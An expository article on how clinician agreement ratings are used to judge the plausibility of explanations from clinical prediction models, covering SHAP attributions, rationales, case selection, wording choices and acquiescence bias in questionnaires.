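# Clinician Ratings as a Test of Whether Model Explanations Are Plausible

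## What clinicians are asked to judge, and why

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that takes recorded facts about a patient, such as age, diagnoses and blood results, and returns the probability of some outcome, such as death in hospital. Developers fit the program to the records of earlier patients whose outcomes they know. The fitted program is often too complicated for anyone to tell from inspecting it why one patient came out at 15% and another at 3%. Developers therefore add an explanation of why the model gave each prediction. To check the explanation, they often turn it into sentences and ask clinicians how much they agree. These ratings measure plausibility, which is how well an explanation fits what a clinician believes or finds reasonable.

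A hypothetical 78-year-old man is in hospital with heart failure. The model estimates his risk of dying before discharge at 15%, compared with an average of 6% across its training records. The explanation has three lines.

| Feature | Value | Effect on predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serum sodium | 129 mmol/L (low) | +6 percentage points |
| Age | 78 years | +5 percentage points |
| Systolic blood pressure | 142 mmHg | −2 percentage points |

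The three effects bring the total from 6% to 15%. A researcher turns the first line into an explanation statement, "This patient's low sodium raises his risk of dying in hospital", and a cardiologist rates it 5 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

The statement can be read as a claim about the model, that a sodium of 129 raised its estimate by six points, or as a claim about heart failure, that patients with low sodium die more often than patients with normal sodium. The cardiologist has treated many such patients but has never seen inside the model, so she is judging the second claim when she gives the statement a 5, even if the researcher wanted to know about the first.

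### Attributions, heatmaps and rationales

The man's table is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the prediction. The most common method is SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, 2025) describes SHAP as removing features, observing how the prediction changes and working out each feature's contribution. The contributions are additive, so the baseline plus all of them equals the prediction.

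*Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* reports a case from a model that classified patients by whether their diabetes had gone into remission. The baseline probability was 0.385, and the patient's was 0.240. Eating one meal a day lowered it by 0.080, four snacks a day and a current weight of 67 kg by 0.039 each, and a weight regain of 24% by 0.030. The remaining features together raised it by 0.043.

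A heatmap explains a model's output for an image by colouring the regions that contributed to it. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026) tried two heatmap methods on mammograms. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration but wrote in their own names. One method, Ablation CAM, removes parts of the network in turn and measures what each contributed to the prediction.

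A rationale is an explanation written in sentences, usually by a language model. For the man with heart failure, it might read, "His low sodium suggests advanced disease, and at 78 he has little reserve." SHAP's values are tied to the predicted 15% by their sum, but a rationale has no such constraint. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses text generators that learn from explanations written by people. Such training favours text that people find convincing, but does not guarantee that the text matches what the predictor did.

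### Why there is no answer key

A hospital can check the model's prediction against whether the man dies or goes home, and among thousands of patients with a predicted risk of 15%, about 15% should die. It has no such record for checking the explanation, because nothing in the man's chart shows that sodium should account for six points of his risk.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges cannot fill this gap, because people who understood the model well enough to mark its explanations would not need them. For similar reasons, nobody can supply the correct explanations as labels. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, hold that whether an explanation is true depends on the model's own prediction process. A clinician judges the patient by a separate process, so her reasoning cannot serve as the standard, even where it overlaps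 with the model's.

A model's developers can read every number in it, and they use this access to test explanations. Lago and colleagues describe several such tests. A researcher can delete the top-ranked feature and see whether the prediction moves most, or scramble the model's internal numbers and see whether the explanation changes. She can also try the explanation method on a transparent model, such as a decision tree, whose reasoning she can read directly. Each test has a weakness. Deletion can present the model with an unusual patient who has no sodium value, and success on a decision tree may not carry over to a neural network. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats all such tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that existing criteria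 rank explanations differently, so a developer choosing between two explanations could get opposite answers from two respectable tests.

Even in medical imaging, where experts can outline the disease, the outline shows where the disease is, not necessarily what the classifier used. Lago and colleagues went further by using 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with one lesion in a known position, and scoring heatmaps by their overlap with the lesion. But in their own example, a heatmap that highlights patient information in the background of an image would score badly on overlap and could still be an exact account of a flawed classifier.

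Researchers turn to clinicians partly because no better test is available. A developer can see that sodium counted for six points but may not know whether that makes sense in heart failure. Clinicians do know, and they also tend to ask for plausibility. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a study with 112 clinicians and developers in which the developers prioritized interpretability of the model and the clinicians prioritized clinical plausibility.

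Resources also affect the choice of method. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* sets out a standard division of evaluation methods into computed proxies, simplified experiments with lay people, and studies in which domain experts perform real tasks. The last kind suits medicine best but takes considerable resources. Researchers can use a rating questionnaire to get experts' judgments with fewer resources, because the experts don't have to perform the real task.

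The practice is common but far from universal. Jin and colleagues cite a review of papers that introduced new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Plausibility was the most used of the review's twelve criteria, appearing in 62 of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation. That count includes computed overlap as well as human ratings. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* found that clinicians or other experts reviewed the explanations in 28 of 61 studies. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that 18 of 62 studies explicitly reported validation through physician feedback.

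### What a high rating could refer to

*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) distinguishes several qualities of an explanation by what each has to match. When these are adapted to clinician ratings, plausibility depends on the clinician's beliefs, faithfulness on the model, medical truth on patients, and usefulness on the decision at hand. The paper also distinguishes factual truth from agreement with accepted professional knowledge. In a questionnaire for clinicians, such agreement is hard to tell from plausibility because most of the raters' beliefs came from professional training.

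Any one of the four can hold without the others. A language model might add to the man's table the remark that his admission on a Saturday night raised his risk. Many clinicians would accept that, because weekend wards have fewer staff. The remark would be plausible but meet none of the other three if the prediction model never received the day of admission, weekend patients at this hospital died no more often than others, and knowing the day changed nothing about his care.

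Faithfulness, or fidelity as some authors call it, is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did to reach its prediction. Imagine that the training hospital once gave a block of record numbers to patients from a hospice, and that the model picked up the pattern. An attribution with the line "record number: +4 points" would then be exact. Clinicians would reject it, and rightly as far as medicine goes: the pattern is gone among today's patients, and the line is no help in treating the man. (A developer hunting for faults would be very glad of it.)

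The opposite failure can have a simpler cause. In *Governing Clinical AI Deployment*, Yu, Collaco and colleagues (2026) report a fault in the software that wrote explanations for their logistic regression, a model that multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds the results. A feature's contribution relative to the average patient is its coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the average, but the software did not subtract the average. Sodium is always well above zero, so the explanations listed it as increasing risk in almost every case, whatever its value.

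Suppose such a model has an invented coefficient of +0.02 for sodium, and the average sodium is 138. The man with heart failure has a sodium of 129, so the correct contribution is 0.02 × (129 − 138) = −0.18 on the model's internal scale (log-odds), which means his low sodium lowered the prediction. The faulty version doesn't subtract the average and gives 0.02 × 129 = +2.58. The cardiologist reads that the man's sodium raised his risk, finds this entirely reasonable, and marks 5.

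A statement is medically true if the relation it asserts holds in patients. Suppose that among people admitted with heart failure, those with higher blood pressure die less often in hospital. The blood pressure line is then true, even if a clinician who thinks of high pressure as a danger disagrees with it. It would still be true if it were unfaithful, because the model ignores blood pressure and the software has attributed the effect of a related kidney test to it, or useless, because the man's treatment is the same either way.

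Truth also depends on whether the statement is about association or cause. Low sodium may accompany severe heart failure without causing the deaths, in which case "patients with low sodium die more often" is true and "correcting his sodium would lower his risk" is false. The cardiologist's rating of 5 does not show which statement she had in mind. In the bariatric surgery study, the researchers stress that SHAP values show association within the model, and one endocrinologist on their panel warned that clinicians might mistake the size of a SHAP value for a clinical effect. The paper makes a different kind of error when it describes the sample patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, as "persisting hyperglycemia" at 5.5%, although its own definition of remission requires a value below 6.5%. The SHAP value for HbA1c may be faithful to the model even though this description of the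 patient is false.

Usefulness is whether an explanation helps someone do a task better. Lago and colleagues hold that only studies with medical professionals can establish it, for instance by having them do the task with and without the explanation. An explanation can be useful without being plausible, faithful or true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users do better with the highlighting, even though it has no connection to how the model reached its output. A clinical version would print "low sodium lowers his risk" whenever the prediction was badly off. That line is implausible, unfaithful and false, but clinicians would learn from it to overrule those predictions.

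### Two definitions of plausibility

Most authors define plausibility as agreement with knowledge of the subject. Lago and colleagues define it as alignment with domain knowledge or expert labels, and their example for tabular data is an attribution that ranks high blood pressure and cholesterol as important for heart disease. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes it as alignment with human knowledge and intuition, and notes that others use names such as "coherence" or "comprehensibility" for much the same thing. CLIX-M, a reporting checklist by Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), also uses "coherence".

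In *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025) instead define plausibility as the degree to which an explanation agrees with the user's understanding of the model's inner workings. They credit similar wording to Jacovi and Goldberg, but the 2020 paper describes plausibility as "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", which is also close to the definition in Rizzo and colleagues' own abstract.

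The same line can be plausible under one definition and implausible under the other. If the cardiologist learns that the model tends to rely on administrative codes, "record number: +4 points" becomes plausible in the second sense but remains absurd in the first. If she learns that the model has no access to blood tests, the sodium line becomes implausible in the second sense but remains plausible in the first. The second definition suits raters who have some understanding of the model, such as engineers or clinicians who have used it for a long time. Most questionnaires go to people without that understanding and ask them about medicine. From here on, plausibility therefore means fit with what the clinician believes or finds reasonable about patients and disease, as in the first definition.

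That still leaves open whose beliefs count. Jin and colleagues express plausibility as P = similarity(E_human, E_AI), where the two terms are the human's explanation and the machine's. When researchers compute the score, E_human is recorded, for example as an outline that a radiologist drew around a tumour. When they ask for ratings, E_human is the explanation the rater has in mind, which may differ between two cardiologists. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) says that the ability to judge an explanation depends on expertise, and that ambiguous tasks may have several valid explanations. A clinician may therefore give a low rating because they would have explained the case in a different, equally defensible way.

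### Rating a medical claim and rating an attitude

The cardiologist's answer sheet consists of Likert items, which are statements that people rate on an ordered scale of agreement. Five-point scales are common, but some researchers use four points, which removes the neutral option. In *Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification*, nine laboratory staff looked at 18 images and rated whether the features and explanation matched their own reasoning. They could answer "agree", "somewhat agree", "somewhat disagree" or "disagree". On average, 96.9% of the answers were "agree" or "somewhat agree".

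Clinicians can use the same scale to rate medical claims and to report their own attitudes. "This patient's low sodium raises his risk of dying in hospital" is a medical claim that patient records could in principle show to be wrong. "This explanation increases my trust in the model" describes the rater's attitude, which patient records can't test. A cardiologist can agree fully with the sodium statement and still distrust the program because it left out kidney function. Attitude items are common. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* found that trust in the system and understanding of it were the properties evaluated most often, and that trust was sometimes measured with a single question. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale, used in *Explainable AI for Well-Being Prediction From Lifestyle Data*, averages eight items on how satisfied the user is with an explanation.

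Problems arise when one questionnaire mixes the two kinds of question and the researchers report the total as validation. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists rated explanations of heartbeat classifications. Eleven found the explanation of a normal beat plausible, and eleven agreed that the report increased their trust. Nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid, so at least two of those whose trust had increased did not say this. In the bariatric surgery study, five clinicians gave average scores of 4.60 and 4.20 to two items on fit with clinical knowledge, and 3.60 and 3.80 to two items on how easily they could interpret the plots. The mean of all four scores, 4.05, understates the fit with clinical knowledge and overstates how easy the plots were to interpret.

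Some teams score clinical plausibility separately from other qualities. In *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, two evaluators scored a language model's narratives for clinical consistency and for whether each narrative ranked the risk factors as SHAP did. They passed 99 of 100 narratives on each check. The second check requires no clinical judgment because the evaluator only compares two lists. But it assumes the SHAP ranking is correct, so it would miss an error in SHAP's account of the model.

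## Turning an explanation into statements to rate

Before clinicians can rate the sodium line, a researcher has to turn "+6 percentage points" into a statement they can agree or disagree with. The researcher also has to choose the patients, the features to show and the other questionnaire items. Each of these choices, including the wording, can change the clinicians' answers while the model and its SHAP values stay the same.

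### Choosing the cases

The most thorough option is to use every patient in the model's test set, as *Graph neural networks for networked analysis of gestational diabetes risk factors* reports doing. Three specialists reviewed a list of the ten most important risk factors for each patient, and a factor counted as plausible if at least two accepted it. The resulting percentage describes the model's ordinary output, good and bad, but the review takes a lot of specialists' time.

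Other researchers show raters a small selection of cases. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, the 12 cardiologists saw reports on "representative" normal and arrhythmic heartbeats, which also appear as the paper's case studies. This selection leaves out unusual beats, where a model and its explanation are more likely to be wrong. The cardiologists also rated five general statements about the reports rather than each line, so a single wrong line in an otherwise good report could easily have had no effect on the ratings.

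Yu and colleagues tried to include explanations of varying quality by using a computed score to pick 50 cases, ten at each of five levels from "Excellent" to "Boilerplate". Part of the score rewarded explanations that repeated the patient's features word for word, even if the medical content was wrong. The "Poor" cases were meant to score about 0.25 but scored 0.443, and the "Excellent" cases were meant to score about 0.80 but scored 0.314. Three physicians rated the usefulness of the "Excellent" explanations at 3.30 out of 5 and of the "Poor" ones at 1.00. The set therefore did contain good and bad explanations, but the score ranked these two groups in the wrong order.

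### Choosing the features or phrases

The explanation for the man with heart failure has three lines, but many clinical models use dozens of features, and researchers usually turn only the largest contributions into statements. The attribution method affects which contributions are largest. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With a different method, the cardiologist might not see a statement about sodium.

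When the model reads text, the researcher also has to decide where a phrase starts and stops. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) explains each diagnosis code that a model assigns to a discharge summary by finding the four consecutive words with the highest average importance and adding five words on either side. In an earlier study that used such snippets, a clinician marked 42% of them as "informative". Ten of the 14 words are included only because they are near the important four. If the four important words were "was started on warfarin" and the next five included "atrial fibrillation", the clinician might well call the snippet informative because of the added words.

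Gehrmann, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing deep learning and concept extraction based methods for patient phenotyping*, used phrases and medical concepts instead of sentences as the items to rate. They had trained models to decide from 1,610 discharge summaries whether a patient had any of ten conditions, such as depression or advanced heart disease. One model was a neural network that picked out informative phrases in the raw text. Another used standard medical concepts that a program called cTAKES had extracted from the notes. The researchers took the five most important features for each condition from each model, which gave 50 phrases and 50 concepts.

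Clinicians rated each item from 0 to 3 for how closely it related to the condition. A 0 meant unrelated, 1 associated in the rater's own experience, 2 relevant but not a definite sign, and 3 a direct indicator or very relevant. They saw only the name of the condition and weren't told where the items came from. Across 300 ratings, about three per item, the phrases averaged 2.44 and the concepts 1.90, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

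It is less clear that the network had found better evidence. A phrase such as "EF 20 30" (an ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out per beat, of 20 to 30%) contains more detail than the concept "Heart", and the clinicians commented that the concepts were generic. They also found it helpful when "depression" appeared among other diseases, because that showed the phrase came from a list of diagnoses. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how much text each explanation showed. Hiding the origin of the explanations also had limited effect, since one set looks like chart notes and the other like dictionary entries. All the raters had also used the study's definitions to help label the summaries. The one for advanced heart disease mentions an ejection fraction of 30% or less, so "EF 20 30" would have been familiar.

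The format also omits the direction of a feature's effect. Both importance measures in the study are unsigned, so they show how strongly a feature affects the model's output but not whether it raises or lowers it. A clinician who gives "heavy alcohol abuse" a 3 for the condition alcohol abuse confirms that the phrase is relevant, but the same rating would be correct if the model had counted the phrase against the diagnosis.

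### Putting numbers into words

SHAP's +5 points for the man's age is a comparison with the average patient in the training records. Sarpong and Commey list other common references, including an input of all zeros and a sample of training patients, and changing the reference can change the numbers. If the researcher compared the man with patients on a ward where the average age is 88, being 78 could lower his predicted risk. "His age raises his risk" and "his age lowers his risk" would then both describe the same model accurately. If a statement leaves out the comparison, the cardiologist has to supply one, and she may be thinking of a healthy adult or of the other patients on her ward.

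The number can also mean different things. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) compares SHAP with a simpler method that resets one feature to its reference value, leaves the others alone and records how far the prediction moves. The two methods need different sentences, as a model with only two features shows. Suppose it predicts these risks:

| Sodium | Age | Predicted risk |
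|---|---|---|
| average | average | 6% |
| low | average | 8% |
| average | 78 | 9% |
| low | 78 | 17% |

SHAP averages the effect of low sodium over the two orders in which the features can be added. Adding sodium first raises the prediction by 8 − 6 = 2 points, and adding it second raises it by 17 − 9 = 8 points, so the SHAP value is the mean, 5. The simpler method starts from the actual patient and resets only his sodium, which gives 17 − 9 = 8. It is therefore correct to write, "With average sodium, his predicted risk would be 8 points lower." The statement would be false with SHAP's 5 in place of the 8, and no clinician could detect the error.

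Most statements avoid this problem by leaving out the number. This has some justification, since some of the cardiovascular professionals interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* were confused about what SHAP values meant. But a rater who sees only "low sodium raises his risk" can't tell whether sodium contributed six points or a tenth of a point. A rater who thinks sodium matters a little therefore can't object that the model relies on it too much.

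Software often writes the statements, and it can introduce errors. The program Yu and colleagues used labeled Fahrenheit temperatures as Celsius and described normal or low temperatures as "fever". The physicians rated the overall usefulness of the explanations at 2.07 out of 5 on average. The researchers point out that this low score may reflect the faulty text as much as anything else.

Language models make subtler mistakes. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) checks a narrative against the SHAP table for errors of rank, sign and value. For the man with heart failure, a rank error would present age as the most important factor, a sign error would say that low sodium reduced his risk, and a value error would give his sodium as 139. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested several language models on datasets including loan and student data, and found that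 the two smallest got the direction of an effect right only 71–76% of the time. Some errors occurred because the language model wrote what would usually be expected instead of what the table showed. For example, having no checking account counted in a loan applicant's favour, but the narratives presented it as a drawback because it sounds like one.

Errors like this move the text towards what a reader expects. In the man's table, a blood pressure of 142 lowered the prediction by two points, but a language model might well write that his raised blood pressure adds to his risk. Many clinicians would find that easier to accept than the true account, so the mistake could improve the rating.

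### From "contributed to the prediction" to "causes"

The choice of verb matters even when every number is right. Here are four ways to word the sodium line.

| Statement | What would make it true |
|---|---|
| "His sodium of 129 raised the model's estimate." | The model's calculation |
| "Patients with low sodium die more often in hospital." | Death rates among patients |
| "His low sodium raises his risk of dying." | Either death rates or a causal effect, depending on the reader |
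| "His low sodium will cause his condition to worsen." | A causal effect: with his sodium corrected, he would do better |

SHAP can support only the first. Sarpong and Commey explain that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that these are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and which are true even less often.

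Rewording an explanation as a statement to rate can reverse its meaning. *cc-Shapley* (2026) constructs an example in which diabetes and a second factor both affect the same measurement. For illustration, the measurement could be a blood sugar reading and the second factor a sugary meal an hour earlier. Two patients have the same high reading, but only one of them ate the meal. The meal could explain the reading, so a good model gives that patient a lower probability of diabetes, and SHAP gives the meal a negative value. "The recent meal lowered the model's estimate" is correct, but "Sugary meals lower the risk of diabetes" is false. A clinician who marks the second statement "disagree" has found an error in the researcher's wording, not in the model.

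### The cardiomyopathy questionnaire

In *Disease Progression of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy*, Pičulin, Smole and colleagues (2022) used causal wording throughout a questionnaire for heart specialists. Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy is a genetic disease of the heart muscle. The researchers trained models on the records of 2,318 people from a clinic in Florence to predict six measurements ten years ahead, and explained each prediction with SHAP.

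Thirteen experts, with an average of 16 years' experience, completed the questionnaire. Each received the full records of ten patients and forecast how far each of the six measurements would change, on a scale from −3 to 3. They also marked statements drawn from the explanations as true or false. The paper's example is "The current value of parameter LA_d will cause a decrease in LA_d", where LA_d is the diameter of the left atrium, one of the heart's upper chambers.

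The results give, for each feature, the share of experts who agreed with the statement about it.

| Predicted measurement | Features rated | Lowest and highest agreement | Features with at least half agreeing | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYHA class (how far symptoms limit activity) | 4 | 0.62–0.77 | 4 | 0.73 |
| Left ventricle diameter, filled | 6 | 0.15–0.85 | 4 | 0.52 |
| Ejection fraction | 5 | 0.38–0.69 | 2 | 0.49 |
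| Left atrial volume | 4 | 0.15–0.69 | 3 | 0.48 |
| Left ventricle diameter, contracted | 7 | 0.08–0.85 | 3 | 0.47 |
| Left atrial diameter | 6 | 0.08–0.85 | 1 | 0.36 |

Four of the six averages lie between 0.47 and 0.52, which is about what the experts would have produced by guessing at random on a true-or-false question. The mean over all 32 rows of the original results is 0.50.

The experts agreed more often than they would have by guessing. If 13 people toss coins, a split of 11 to 2 or more lopsided happens only about once in 45 tries, so we would expect fewer than one such split among 32 statements, but there were eight. The experts agreed that some statements were right (body surface area for the contracted ventricle, 0.85) and that others were wrong (family history for the same measurement, 0.08). Averaging hides this agreement because the accepted and rejected statements cancel out.

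For three measurements, the models forecast better than the experts, but the experts' agreement with the explanations was low. Pičulin and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The explanations may have been wrong. They may have described real relationships that nobody had yet observed or documented. Or the experts may have found the statements hard to judge, because the task is foreign to medical practice and they had to rely on subjective experience. The researchers conclude that further investigation is needed to distinguish between these possibilities. They also acknowledge that the structured survey form may have introduced bias.

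The wording gives some support to the third reading. One feature used to predict ejection fraction was whether the patient had been given a gene test. The test cannot change how well a heart pumps, so if this statement followed the same "will cause" pattern as the example, it was literally false. Nine of the 13 experts agreed with it, and 11 agreed that the present diameter of the left atrium would cause a change in that same diameter. Many experts seem to have read "will cause" as something like "goes with". Others may have taken it literally and answered "false" to statements they would have accepted as associations. We cannot tell from a true-or-false answer which reading an expert used, and some of the "true" answers may come from acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content.

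The results also omit the direction of each statement. Only two of the 13 experts agreed with the statement about atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and left atrial diameter. In the paper's sample explanation, fibrillation increased the predicted diameter. The experts' rejection is surprising if they read that fibrillation would cause an increase, but it may be what one would expect from cardiologists if they read "decrease". Almost all the reported shares are multiples of 1/13, which suggests that each comes from one statement about one patient, so something unusual about that patient could also have decided the answer.

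The experts agreed most with the explanations for NYHA class, which the model predicted best, and least with those for left atrial diameter, which it predicted worst. Six measurements are too few to show whether poor models yield poor explanations, and the model for the contracted ventricle was an exception, with the second-smallest error but the second-lowest agreement.

### What else the rater sees

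Along with the statement, a rater may see the patient's record, the model's prediction, the eventual outcome or the name of the method that produced the explanation. Any of these can affect the rating.

The physicians in the study by Yu and colleagues saw what had happened to each patient and whether the model had been right. A physician who knows that the man with heart failure died may accept almost any statement about his risk factors. If she knows the model was wrong, she may look for the fault in its explanation. The researchers now recommend repeating the ratings with this information hidden.

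In the gestational diabetes study, the specialists did not know which model had produced a list or whether it had classed the patient as high or low risk. This kept them from endorsing a prediction because they liked it, but it also meant they could judge only whether a factor such as body mass index was plausible for this patient, not whether the list made sense as an explanation of the prediction.

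In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four specialists compared pairs of explanations for 50 episodes of care, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each explanation. They first scored the reasoning and how far a clinician could act on it. After locking those scores, they viewed the underlying analyses in a separate window and scored faithfulness. This order kept the analyses, which they needed to judge faithfulness, from influencing the first two scores.

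In *Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification*, nine laboratory staff each saw 18 cell images, along with the model's label and explanation for each. The reported 96.9% agreement is 157 of 162 answers, of which 127 were "agree" and 30 were "somewhat agree". Three of the five negative answers concerned one image, which the dissenters thought showed a reactive lymphocyte, while the study's label was large granular lymphocyte. The only marked disagreement was therefore about the name of the cell, which suggests that some of the agreement elsewhere may also have been agreement with the label.

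The paper does not report including any wrong explanations or explain how the researchers chose the 18 images. Even if they had drawn the images at random, there is about a 97% chance that the classifier would have labeled all 18 correctly, because it is right on 99.84% of cells. The staff found these explanations acceptable, but the survey doesn't show whether they would have noticed a bad one.

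The difference in scale does not explain the contrast with the cardiomyopathy study, because agreement would still have been 78% if every "somewhat agree" had become "false" on a true-or-false question. The tasks differed much more than the scales did. Laboratory staff identify cells by size, shape, colour and granules every day, and they could check each claim against the image. The heart specialists had to judge how a single feature would affect a single measurement over ten years.

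The studies also differed in vocabulary. The blood-cell researchers built their explanations only from features that specialists already use, such as the roundness of the nucleus and the number of its lobes, so an explanation could pick the wrong feature but could not name one foreign to the field. The heart specialists had no such assurance. One of their statements was about whether the patient had had a gene test, which is a fact about the patient's care rather than the heart.

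### Removing bad examples beforehand

Researchers can also filter the finished explanations. *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (Hou and Wang, 2025) surveyed 32 clinicians, 78% of them nurses, about four ways of explaining a model that predicts death in hospital from admission notes. Two methods highlight words in the note. LIME alters or removes words and measures how the prediction changes, while the other method uses the model's internal attention weights. A third retrieves similar past patients. In the fourth, the language model GPT-4 writes a rationale with the top three reasons for and against the predicted outcome.

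The examples came from four patients, two who had died and two who had survived. Before the survey, the researchers reviewed the explanations to make sure none contained "obviously incorrect or irrelevant information". A glaring error in one example could have led a clinician to reject a method that usually works. Each participant then saw one example of each method and rated how understandable, reasonable and useful it was. Participants rated the rationales highest, with no negative ratings for being understandable or reasonable, and the attention highlights lowest.

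These ratings cover only explanations that had already passed the review. One method might produce nonsense for 40 patients in 100 and another for 5 in 100. If the researchers discard the nonsense and show clinicians one good example from each method, the clinicians may rate the two equally, although the first would fail eight times as often on a ward. Similarly, the absence of negative ratings for the rationales does not show how often GPT-4 writes an unreasonable one.

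The review may also have treated the methods unequally. Choosing a different patient is an easy way to avoid an obvious error in a rationale, but it would not have avoided the attention method's highlighting of words such as "of" and "with", which appear in every admission note. Twenty-one participants complained that the method's highlights had little relevance to the outcome. The attention method's low rating may therefore reflect its everyday performance more accurately than the rationales' high rating reflects theirs.

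Hou and Wang do not report how many explanations they rejected. A count for each method would have given readers a rough failure rate to compare with the ratings. Including some of the rejected explanations in the survey would have tested whether clinicians rated them lower.

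## Positive and negated wording

If researchers show clinicians only medically sound explanations, "agree" is the right answer to every item, so a cardiologist who weighs each statement gives the same answers as one who simply ticks "agree" every time. Researchers can try to tell the two apart by reversing some statements so that the right answer is "disagree". This is an imperfect check, partly because people misread reversed statements and partly because many medical claims have no single opposite.

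### What a one-sided questionnaire leaves open

Acquiescence has several possible sources, including haste, politeness and deference. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, mentions a reluctance to contradict the questionnaire's assumed authority. Clinicians may also feel this reluctance, since the statements come from a research team and a computer model, sometimes at their own hospital. Braun cites a 1999 review by the survey researcher Jon Krosnick that puts the effect at around 10%. That figure is for surveys in general, and the effect could be larger or smaller among clinicians answering questions about their own field.

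Suppose 10 of 100 raters agree with every statement. If 50 of the 100 agree with a particular statement, the 50 include 40 of the other 90 raters, or 44% of them. If 97 agree, they include 87 of the other 90, which is still 97%. Acquiescence therefore matters most when opinion is divided, as it was among the heart specialists in the cardiomyopathy study, and hardly at all when nearly everyone would have agreed anyway.

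The calculation requires the ten in a hundred, which can't be measured with a questionnaire made only of statements drawn from the model. Van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013), in *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*, point out that when all the items run in one direction, an acquiescent person's answers look the same as those of someone who really agrees with them all. The survey in *Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification* has this problem. Five of the nine laboratory staff rejected one explanation out of 18, and the other four rejected none. Their answers don't show whether those four checked every explanation and found it right or didn't check any.

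In the cardiomyopathy survey by Pičulin and colleagues, only one of the 13 experts accepted the statement about family history and the contracted ventricle, so at most one can have been agreeing with everything. Experts could still have leaned towards "true" when they were unsure, which may have been often because the statements were about the heart ten years ahead.

Including even one item for which agreement is unfavorable can help identify raters who agree with everything. In *ChatGPT Makes Medicine Easy to Swallow* (2022), radiologists rated 45 radiology reports that ChatGPT had rewritten in simple language, on a scale from 1 (fully agree) to 5 (fully disagree). The median rating was 2 for both factual correctness and completeness. For whether patients might draw wrong conclusions and come to harm, it was 4, which is not how radiologists who agreed with everything would have answered.

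However, a report's potential for harm doesn't depend only on whether it is correct. A small error may harm nobody, and a patient may draw a harmful conclusion from a correct report. A considerable share of the answers on harm were "neutral" or "agree", and a radiologist could have given either answer without contradiction after calling the same report correct. The harm item makes it unlikely that radiologists agreed with every statement regardless of its content, but it cannot measure a milder tendency to agree.

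### Negated and opposite statements

To measure acquiescence, a researcher needs a second statement that people should reject as strongly as they accept the original. This is commonly a negated or an opposite statement. A negated statement adds "not", as in "This patient's low sodium does not raise his risk of dying in hospital." An opposite statement changes the direction, as in "This patient's low sodium lowers his risk of dying in hospital." Questionnaire writers mostly use negation. Van Sonderen and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 2,000 questionnaire items in which 81% of the reversed ones were negations.

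Positive and negated wordings are not interchangeable. Elek, Cígler and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items*, distinguish pairs such as "alive" and "dead", where one must be true, from pairs such as "small" and "large", where neither need be. They describe an earlier study in which people of average height disagreed with both "I am tall" and "I am short". A researcher who expected the two answers to be opposites would call them inconsistent, although both were true.

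"Raises his risk" and "lowers his risk" also leave out a third possibility, that sodium makes no difference. The table gives the answers we would expect from clinicians with different beliefs.

| What she believes about his low sodium | "It raises his risk" | "It does not raise his risk" | "It lowers his risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It raises his risk | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| It has no effect | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
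| It lowers his risk | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| It depends on something the record leaves out | Neutral or disagree | Neutral or disagree | Neutral or disagree |
| She does not know | Neutral or a guess | Neutral or a guess | Neutral or a guess |

In the column for "It raises his risk", the answer could be "disagree" in four of the five rows. A researcher who sees only that answer cannot tell whether the cardiologist thinks low sodium is protective, thinks it is irrelevant, or wants to know its cause first. She might find it worrying if the man is retaining water because his heart is failing, but much less so if a diuretic caused it. The difference matters to a developer. If the cardiologist thinks low sodium lowers his risk, she contradicts the model, but if she thinks the effect depends on the cause, the model may only be missing a feature.

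"Raises" and "does not raise" together cover every logical possibility, which makes the negated statement seem the better opposite, but in conversation it can mean more than it literally says. Elek and colleagues describe linguistic evidence that people hear "I am not big" as "I am small", but do not hear "I am not small" as "I am big". Similarly, a cardiologist might hear "low sodium does not raise his risk" as a suggestion that low sodium is good for him. If she believes it has no effect, she might then reject the statement even though she agrees with its literal meaning. Elek and colleagues say they have no direct evidence yet of how much such readings matter in questionnaires, and call for experiments.

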